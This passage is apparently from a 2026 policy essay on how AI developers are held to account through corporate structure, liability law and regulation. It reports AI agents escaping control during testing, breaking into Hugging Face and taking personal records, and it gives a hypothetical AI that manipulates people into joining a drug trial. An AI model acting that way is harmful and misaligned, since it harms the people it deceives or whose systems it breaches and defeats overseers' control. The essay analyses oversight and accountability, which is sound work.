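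To bring that suit, shareholders in a private company must together own at least 2% of its shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic listed in November 2026, 2% would be $30 billion, so going public allowed many more investors to sue.

Shareholders who sued the directors would still struggle to win. The statute protects a decision by informed, disinterested directors unless nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it, so a board could favour profit or safety quite heavily. The company must send its shareholders a statement on its public purpose at least every two years, but need not send it to anyone else.

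The status does give cautious directors useful protection, though it is much less effective at compelling restraint. If directors turned down a profitable release because it might help someone build a weapon, a shareholder would have trouble arguing that they had acted improperly by putting the public first.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" that separates the right to share in the company's profits from the right to run it.

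| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, from one share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors, from one share | No |
| E | Employees other than those co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
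| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the founders' votes decide the other three. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, hold two of those three seats.

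If every public investor voted against a proposal that the founders supported, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that Class A shareholders generally can't affect an outcome "regardless of how they vote". They can't elect or remove a director, replace the chief executive or force the company to adopt a safety policy. The founders keep the same percentage of the vote even if the company issues more shares.

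Public shareholders have some blocking power in unusual cases. The founders' 50.1% can't pass a measure that needs two-thirds of the vote, so a large enough bloc of investors could stop it. Delaware law also gives each class of shares a separate vote on charter changes that would damage its rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that if most founders can't agree how to vote their special share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, which would leave the decision to public shareholders.

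Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four of the seven founders must agree to direct the special share. The share lapses only after the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. If exactly three remained, two of them could control most of the votes at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

After the founders' share lapses, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This would slow any hostile takeover, including one by a buyer who wants the models for a bad purpose, but it would also slow shareholders who had a good reason to replace the board.

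### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

The trust is the part of Anthropic's structure most obviously meant to restrain the company. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees have no financial interest in the company, so that they can balance the public's interests against the shareholders'. The trustees can elect and remove most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But they have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

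Anthropic's shareholders have always been able to overrule the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023 Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that investors might abolish the body meant to resist them.

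In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that this power has now moved and that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The share classes are consistent with this. The founders' 50.1% voting control doesn't apply to the trust's directors, so the founders would need another source of power, and Anthropic created the Class E shares to let employees vote on a few special matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that these shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

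*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company charter in force before the listing and found no clause that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the trust must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

Mowshowitz's conclusion is probably right, but how well the trust is protected depends on how many employees would have to agree and which changes they could make. If a bare majority can remove it, the trust can restrain the founders only while it is popular with the staff. A high threshold would make it fairly secure. Moving this power from investors to employees should help when investors want the company to take more risks, since staff may care more about its mission. It helps less when the founders are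 the problem, because employees chose to work for them and most own shares too.

The trust has also been slow to use its power. A director resigned in May, and the trustees had not filled the seat by 7 October. Although the trust could choose a majority of the board, loops notes that the vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three by other shareholders, with Dario Amodei entitled to break ties.

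### OpenAI's board and its restructuring

In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to do what Anthropic's trust is supposed to make possible. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and investors had no vote. But nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back in four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

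An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, so the board may have been wrong about Altman. Its failure is still directly relevant to Anthropic, because a board can dismiss a chief executive only if the company can keep operating afterwards, and that depends on staff, investors and suppliers. OpenAI's employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because a sale of their shares was pending. Anthropic's employees might also have a formal vote on the body that appointed the directors.

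In October 2025, OpenAI turned its operating business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. To obtain the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law, OpenAI agreed that these directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. A foundation committee can halt the release of a model.

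This requirement is stronger than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation because directors must leave profit out of safety decisions instead of balancing profit against safety. Public officials can also enforce the agreement, whereas only the company and groups of its long-standing shareholders can enforce Anthropic's trust.

But the power to halt releases would not have helped at Hugging Face, where the incident was caused mainly by an unreleased research model. The committee also oversees safety practices more generally, but it could have asked about the missing monitors only if it had known to do so.

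The agreement could also change. An expert whom Fortune (2026) interviewed before OpenAI's expected stock-market listing thought the company might ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms if the structure lowered its valuation. OpenAI has already moved from a nonprofit to a company that capped investors' profits, and then to one without the cap, as it needed more money.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case was pending, but offered an expedited trial that autumn. The court later set the trial for spring 2026. OpenAI finished restructuring months before then, so even a plaintiff with Musk's resources didn't get a trial first.

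### Alphabet and the effect of structure

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, with no trust and no duty to balance profit against a public purpose. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. Public shareholders have little power at Alphabet because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes through special shares.

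Alphabet's directors can still refuse to release a dangerous model if they believe a disaster would hurt the company in the long run, and a court would be very unlikely to interfere. The legal difference between Alphabet and Anthropic therefore matters mainly for harms that would never cost the company much, such as a secret arrangement that helped a government weaken its opponents.

Lévesque (2026) wrote *Public Good or Private Gain?* for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. The report compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to find out whether structure affects what companies do, and Lévesque finds that it largely does not. Lévesque argues that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" when money conflicts with mission, whatever their charters say. Frontier AI costs so much that each company has to keep investors interested. Anthropic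 made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, even with revenue of $33.2 billion.

Other evidence supports a weaker version of this. All three companies and Meta admitted to rogue behaviour by their models in 2026, although their structures are quite different, so a charter evidently doesn't ensure good containment. OpenAI's history also suggests that a company's need for money can change its structure more easily than the structure can limit that need.

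Lévesque goes too far in claiming that the companies resolve any such tension in favour of financial interest. Anthropic risked government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment tests. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after Lévesque's report appeared. These sacrifices were small compared with the companies' revenue, and some may have improved their reputations, but a company that cared only about next quarter's results would not have made them.

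Comparing the structures of only three companies also establishes little. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together because they disagreed with its approach, then designed a company to suit their beliefs. If Anthropic is more careful, the founders' beliefs may explain both its conduct and its charter.

### Founders whom nobody can outvote

The best defence of Anthropic's arrangement is that somebody has to be able to turn down a profitable but dangerous step, and public investors are poorly suited to that role. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests, even in the long term. Investors who buy shares after reading that can't easily claim they were deceived if the company slows down. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

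One good example is the training delay, which Anthropic announced less than two weeks after listing, when most companies try hard to please new investors. Mowshowitz had concluded in October that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own, so the founders were somewhat more willing to slow down than the prospectus had led a careful reader to expect.

Votes are only one of the pressures on directors. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, roughly six times the $131 billion it has on hand. It needs enormous sales or further investment to cover the difference, and customers and suppliers can apply pressure without a vote. The company also describes using AI to improve AI as central to its business, and expects to lose to its rivals if that effort fails.

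The founders still have a lot of money at stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so each founder holds roughly 1.4%, worth about $21 billion at the expected valuation. Giving away 80% would leave each with about $4 billion, and a founder who cares about the charities receiving the donations also has a reason to keep the share price up.

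A founder who controls most of a company's votes can ignore investors who want more caution as well as those who want more profit. Mark Zuckerberg has that control at Meta, where shareholders tried for years to raise concerns about child safety at annual meetings and the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

Requiring four of seven founders to agree is better than leaving control to one person, because it would make it harder for a lone chief executive to use a model to seize power. But these seven have worked closely together for years, and two are siblings, so they are less likely to check one another than seven strangers would be. How well the arrangement protects the public depends on whether the founders remain careful, which makes the trust important.

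The trust's four members in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. They would probably recognise financial misconduct or an improper deal with a government. They would find it harder to judge whether a model is safe enough to build its successor, and would need advice from experts who don't work for the executives.

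### Accountability to owners and trustees

The three-part test first requires a company to answer to someone. Anthropic's public shareholders can ask questions, but they can't act on their judgement by voting. Its trustees can act on theirs, unless the founders and employees combine against them. OpenAI's foundation can replace the company's directors, and two attorneys general can object if the foundation neglects its mission. Alphabet's outside shareholders can also ask questions, but Page and Brin together can outvote nearly any opposition.

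The second requirement is information, and getting it is the main obstacle for everyone on this list. Shareholders preparing an oversight suit can inspect some company records, but amendments to Delaware law in 2025 largely confined them to formal board materials. If staff never told the board about a dangerous test, the board's minutes won't mention it. Directors can demand more, but they depend on executives for most of what they know. OpenAI's board said it dismissed Altman for a lack of candour.

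A stock market listing helps somewhat, because investors can sue a public company that misleads them about its safety. Boeing shareholders brought such a case in federal court after the door-plug accident, and it survived a motion to dismiss. The case was still pending in August, but an appeals court had just reversed the decision letting the shareholders sue as a class, because they had no sound way to calculate everyone's losses.

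Nearly all these arrangements are weak on the third requirement, a serious consequence. Oversight suits rarely succeed, and insurers often pay the settlements. Dismissal would hurt a chief executive much more, but OpenAI's directors tried it and lost their own seats. If Anthropic's founders agreed on a lawful but dangerous use of an internal model, the four directors chosen by the trust could overrule them. But those directors would depend on the founders to tell them about it, and would then have to persuade the staff to keep working.

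## Lawsuits and legal liability

People injured by a model can sue the developer for their own losses, though not through a shareholder suit. They would usually sue under tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation from whoever is responsible. The threat of such claims should also prevent some injuries, because it gives developers a financial reason to avoid them.

Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in damage, which is $5 million on average. A developer that would have to pay for all the damage should be willing to spend up to $5 million on a safeguard that removes the risk, which is also what the safeguard is worth to the people it protects. The developer knows the model better than an official would and has a financial reason to find the best safeguard, so no official has to work out which one that is. But this works only if victims can learn whose model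 hurt them, win their case and collect the money.

### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts usually interpret reasonable care narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. With AI, they would probably ask whether the developer had done the usual safety training and testing, not whether it should have built the model at all. If someone then jailbroke the model and used it for a massive scam, the developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

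A developer can also argue that the criminal who misused the model, not the company, caused the harm. Courts are less receptive to this argument when the crime was foreseeable, and a company that warned in its system card that a model could help hackers would struggle to argue that a hack was unforeseeable. But the claimant would still have to show that better safeguards would have prevented the attack, which is difficult if the attacker could have switched to an open model.

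When an agent acts on its own, there is no criminal to blame. A California law in effect since January 2026 also bars companies that developed or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). This doesn't make the company automatically liable. In a negligence case, the claimant must still identify something people at the company should have done differently.

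Product liability focuses more on the product than on the company's conduct. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Many courts also require proof that a safer design was feasible, which takes much the same evidence as proving negligence. A court must also accept that a model is a product, which OpenAI disputes in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company also argued that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. Even if the claimants win, product liability is a poor fit for models used internally, such as the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had never sold.

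Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove that the developer was careless. People who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were, because courts consider these activities abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a company can follow every accepted practice and still put the public in danger. The victim of a jailbroken model would then have to show that the harm was foreseeable and came from what makes such models dangerous, but not that the safeguards fell below the industry's standard.

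Courts might resist strict liability, because an activity normally has to be uncommon to count as abnormally dangerous, and huge numbers of people use chatbots. But the activity Weil has in mind is training frontier models, which is rare. Others fear that strict liability would slow useful innovation. Weil replies that it would hold back a model only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when developers should hesitate. This is less convincing for benefits that the developer can't charge for. If a model speeds up medical research, many of the people it helps will never pay the developer, but the developer would still have to pay everyone the model hurt.

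### Harm that exceeds the company's wealth

Even a claimant who is certain to win can't collect more than the company has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects the company's behaviour beforehand. Suppose a company takes precautions that cost x, the probability of an accident is then p(x), and an accident causes a loss of L. The best precautions for society as a whole are those that minimise

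x + p(x)L

If the company's wealth, y, is less than L, it can lose only y. Assuming it cares only about its average result, it will minimise

x + p(x)y

and take too little care.

For example, a 0.1% risk of $1 trillion in harm costs society $1 billion on average. A company worth $100 billion would lose all of that if the disaster happened, but no more, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would therefore spend at most a tenth of what preventing the risk is worth to society.

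The company would also have no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. Halving the damage to $500 billion would save society $500 million on average, but the company would go bankrupt either way. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* therefore analyses precautions that make accidents less severe separately from those that make them rarer. The distinction matters for dangerous models because some important precautions, such as being able to shut down runaway agents quickly, mostly limit the damage.

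The largest developers have more to lose than the company in the example. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand this autumn and an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, so its owners would lose a great deal in a disaster even if victims could collect only part of that value. But at $10 million per death, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, nearly seven times Anthropic's expected valuation.

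Shavell found that a negligence rule can give such companies a better incentive than strict liability. If an $80 million precaution would halve the 0.1% risk, the company in the example wouldn't take it under strict liability, because doing so would save only $50 million. Under a negligence rule, if a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would free the company from liability and save it $100 million. But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a careless company can sometimes show that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. If it could show this for half the disasters, the precaution would again save it only $50 million.

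In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that the state should focus on deterrence and hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes, rather than enforcing safety rules in advance. Weil broadly agreed about deterrence but thought Anthropic's version much too weak, because a developer would be liable only if its safety plan fell short of best practice. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and even a much smaller catastrophe could leave the courts unable to function.

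### Compulsory insurance and near misses

Requiring developers to buy insurance might fix this problem. If the company in the example had to insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $1 billion, so it would have to take the whole risk into account before going ahead. If the insurer could see that the $80 million precaution halved the risk, it should cut the premium by $500 million, and the company would then buy the precaution.

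Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can give a company less reason to be careful than it had without insurance if the insurer can't see how careful it is. The premium would then stay the same whatever the company did, and the company would no longer have even its own $100 billion at stake. An insurer could probably check whether a developer's monitors were running during tests, but would find it much harder to tell whether staff took the alerts seriously.

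It is also doubtful that anyone would sell $1 trillion of cover. Under Weil's proposal, as Harvard College described it before his February 2026 talk, the required insurance would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Regulators would have to estimate the most harm each model could plausibly do, and Weil accepts that this would require better ways of testing models.

A law could instead require a minimum level of wealth. Shavell objects that this would exclude companies that could pay for the average harm but not the worst case. In the example, the average harm is $1 billion and the worst case is $1 trillion. Both requirements would also favour the richest developers and could prevent small ones from publishing powerful open models. They would therefore reduce one danger by concentrating control further.

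Shavell also considers making a company's parent or other backers liable, which helps if they have money and can control what the company does. Alphabet has money and controls Google DeepMind. Amazon and Google also have money, but their shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes. If they were liable, they would have a reason to sell their shares but little power to make Anthropic safer.

Weil's main proposal is to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes that haven't happened. His example is an AI that runs a drug trial and, after failing to find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them, but the case also shows that the AI will deceive people to finish a task, and a more capable system with the same fault could do far more harm. A court should therefore add punitive damages for the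 larger risk the developer took.

The rarer such near misses are, the larger those damages must be. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the company with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe could expect about one near miss, and a $1 billion award would cover the whole expected harm. If there were only ten, the company would have a 1% chance of a near miss, and the award would have to be $100 billion, which is everything the company has. Weil accepts that punitive damages wouldn't prevent the most extreme disasters if they came with few warnings.

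In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory damages would rarely be constitutional. A near miss that did $1 million of damage would therefore seldom support a punitive award much above $9 million, however much danger it revealed. A court would also have to estimate the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened, and experts on each side would give very different figures.

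Developers might also respond by preventing the near misses but not the catastrophes. They could train a model to avoid the small, embarrassing deceptions that lead to lawsuits without making it more trustworthy when the stakes are high. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants courts to give most weight to the kinds of harm that a company could reduce only by also reducing the larger risk. That principle is right, but researchers don't yet know enough about why models misbehave to apply it with much confidence.

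These problems help explain a disagreement about how much to rely on lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung thought that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the core problem. His case is strongest for harms that are frequent enough to produce lawsuits and small enough for a developer to pay for. Van der Merwe and his colleagues seem closer to right about rare catastrophes, because the threat of damages could deter such events only under proposals that no court has tested.

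### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

The Hugging Face break-in is close to what Weil means by a near miss, since the agents copied only limited data but showed that a developer could lose control of them. But nobody suing over it has yet asked for punitive damages.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST accuses the company of breaking California's anti-hacking law. It is not seeking damages, but wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

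The main weakness in LASST's case is that LASST itself wasn't hacked. Hugging Face, the company that was, isn't a party to the case. LASST says it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. Another weakness is that the part of the anti-hacking law LASST relies on applies to people who enter a system "knowingly", and OpenAI says its staff didn't know what the agents were doing at Hugging Face. OpenAI can't defend itself by saying that the agents acted autonomously, but it can argue that it lacked the knowledge the law requires.

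California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a broader case on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, roughly a danger to the community, and of misleading people about how safely it tested its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta avoids LASST's difficulty because he doesn't have to show that the agents hacked the state.

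OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The complaint is fair if California takes no action against the other companies, but the reply also helps Bonta, because it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled users, they would total $2.5 billion. An injunction that set conditions on testing could matter more than either fine, because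 OpenAI couldn't comply just by paying.

### Florida's motion and the suits over ChatGPT

Florida has asked for the most drastic order. On 1 June it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, accusing them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings about ChatGPT. The state was already investigating the company, and *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that it widened the investigation to consider criminal charges. In September a federal judge sent the lawsuit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

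On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked that court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also asked it to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop the company from misrepresenting how safe the chatbot is. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes the motion, in which Uthmeier cites the Hugging Face break-in and argues that OpenAI's leaders had themselves asked the government to "tie them to the mast". The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

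If the court granted the whole request, it would restrict OpenAI's work before a model is released, which a damages award can't do. But the original case is largely about how OpenAI marketed a chatbot, so a judge who agreed with Florida might still order changes to ChatGPT without halting research. A judge in one Florida county would also be deciding how a leading developer may train its models, without specialist staff to advise on what counts as an adequate guardrail.

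Victims' families have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, as in the Florida State University cases. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and she argues that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The company has asked the federal court to dismiss the three suits. These claims concern harm to individuals, but they could also set the rules for attacks on power grids or attacks with biological weapons, because the courts may have to decide whether a model is a product and when a developer is liable for a user's crime.

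### What the suits have changed

The clearest change in a developer's conduct came after a 2025 lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. OpenAI soon promised parental controls. In September, Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Attorney General Bonta was "encouraged" by what the company had done since the suit. He had also raised the subject with Altman and other leaders, so pressure from the state may have contributed as much as the family's claim.

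The changes after Hugging Face are harder to credit to lawsuits. OpenAI had quarantined the research model and paused its largest planned training run of that kind by late August, a month before LASST sued. The company may still have acted partly because it expected to end up in court. In August a coalition of attorneys general warned that OpenAI's actions might have broken state and federal laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida's motion hasn't visibly slowed OpenAI, which launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, more than a month after Uthmeier filed the motion.

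Lawsuits and the investigations behind them have produced some information. The public learned about the 80 losses of control from California's complaint. The state also says that agents obtained employee records from some outside organisations, including names, birth dates and addresses. But Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted documents. If the court does not dismiss the case, he can ask it to order fuller disclosure, perhaps including the internal messages that would show whether managers knowingly took risks to save time.

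The threat of lawsuits can also make companies less open. LASST's complaint quotes OpenAI's own account of the tests, so the company's lawyers have a reason to want the next account shorter. Deterrence depends partly on developers admitting mistakes, but an admission currently makes it easier for plaintiffs to win. A court could reduce this problem by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for a smaller penalty.

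### Which group the law deters more

A court can imprison criminals, a threat that companies don't face. Shavell suggests criminal penalties because someone with little money may still fear prison. But the police have to identify and reach offenders first. Suppose a gang expects to collect a $500,000 ransom, and its members would find prison as bad as losing $5 million. If they had a one-in-20 chance of going to prison, the expected punishment would be equivalent to losing $250,000, so the crime would still be worth committing. The threat of prison would deter them only if the chance exceeded one in ten.

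Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish a "disappearing defendant", who escapes the courts, from a judgment-proof one, who can't pay in full. The chance of escaping the courts reduces the expected penalty by the same proportion whatever the harm, but a lack of money reduces it only when the harm exceeds what the defendant has. The table compares a developer worth $100 billion with a gang that has $1 million and a one-in-20 chance of being in court. It leaves out prison and assumes that every claimant who gets to court wins.

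| Total harm | Share the developer expects to pay if victims can always trace the harm to it | Share it expects to pay if they can trace the harm one time in ten | Share the gang expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | 10% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 100% | 10% | 0.005% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 1% | 0.000005% |

The probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. When harm is visible and a developer could afford the damages, as when its agent breaks into another company, the law probably deters developers far more than criminals. That difference is much smaller when the developer can hide what it did. Courts could partly make up for this by multiplying damages, so that a company that expects to be caught one time in ten pays ten times the harm when it is caught. Multiplying damages wouldn't help with a $1 trillion disaster, because the company would run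 out of money before it had paid for the harm even once.

Prison has a limited effect on the comparison between developers and unauthorised actors. A life sentence is the same whether someone kills ten people or a million, so it deters extreme harm no better than moderate harm. Some people who want to release a plague don't expect to survive it, and foreign intelligence officers can usually stay where American police can't arrest them. Weil adds that governments generally can't be sued without their consent, and that officials respond more to politics than to the threat of damages.

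Executives could also go to prison, and may fear prison more than a penalty that falls mainly on their shareholders. But prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person committed a crime, which is difficult when responsibility for a model is divided among several teams.

Making developers liable for misuse could also help when the police can't reach the criminals. If a gang uses a hosted model to attack a hospital and then vanishes, the hospital may still be able to sue the developer, which can screen its customers and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model can't screen users or cut them off after publication, but the threat of liability might affect its decision to publish. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold such a developer liable even if somebody had modified the model. However, collecting damages from a foreign developer with no assets in the victim's country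 might be almost as hard as collecting them from the gang.

Liability is weakest against the abuses of power that most worry critics of the companies. Weil acknowledges that if AI systems interfered with an election, no one would be entitled to bring a tort suit, because no particular voter could claim the loss. A developer that secretly used its AI to help a candidate might therefore face less risk of a tort suit than one whose AI agent broke into a single company's servers.

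## Regulation and voluntary pledges

A regulator can demand information from a developer before its models injure anyone, whereas a tort suit requires a victim. Several laws give regulators some of this power over frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

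### What the laws require

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law's text, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company must follow its framework, but the law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

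A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a model, summarising its risk assessments and saying how much outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't need to publish one for a model it doesn't release, but it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't get these summaries through a records request. The office should therefore learn more than the public about internal use, but only what the companies tell it.

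New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to copy most of California's law. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the main differences are in reporting deadlines and oversight. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, will be able to write further rules without new legislation. Large developers will pay for the office that oversees them.

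The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market, wherever their developers are based. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California relies on public reports, while the EU requires disclosures directly to regulators. The European Commission can also test a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it from the market, powers that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a regulator.

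The Act is weaker on developers' internal use of models. Most of its duties apply only when a developer puts a model on the market, so few of them might apply to a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that calls for assessing risks throughout a model's life, but Meta refused to sign.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
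|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Strictest duties | Developers above 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Models above 10^25 calculations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
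| Internal use | Confidential summaries to the state | Confidential summaries to the state | Mostly indirect |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Fines and revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $5 million an hour. At that rate, it earns California's maximum fine in 12 minutes and New York's in 36. If revenue continued at that rate for a full year, the EU's maximum fine would be about $1.3 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

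A company deciding whether to finish its safety tests would compare the fine with the cost of waiting. If one more day's delay cost Anthropic 1% of that day's revenue, it would lose $1.2 million, more than California's maximum fine for one violation of the company's own framework. A single episode might involve several violations, but even 80 maximum fines would come to only 16 hours' revenue. The EU's fine is large enough to affect the decision if the company thinks there is a reasonable chance it will have to pay.

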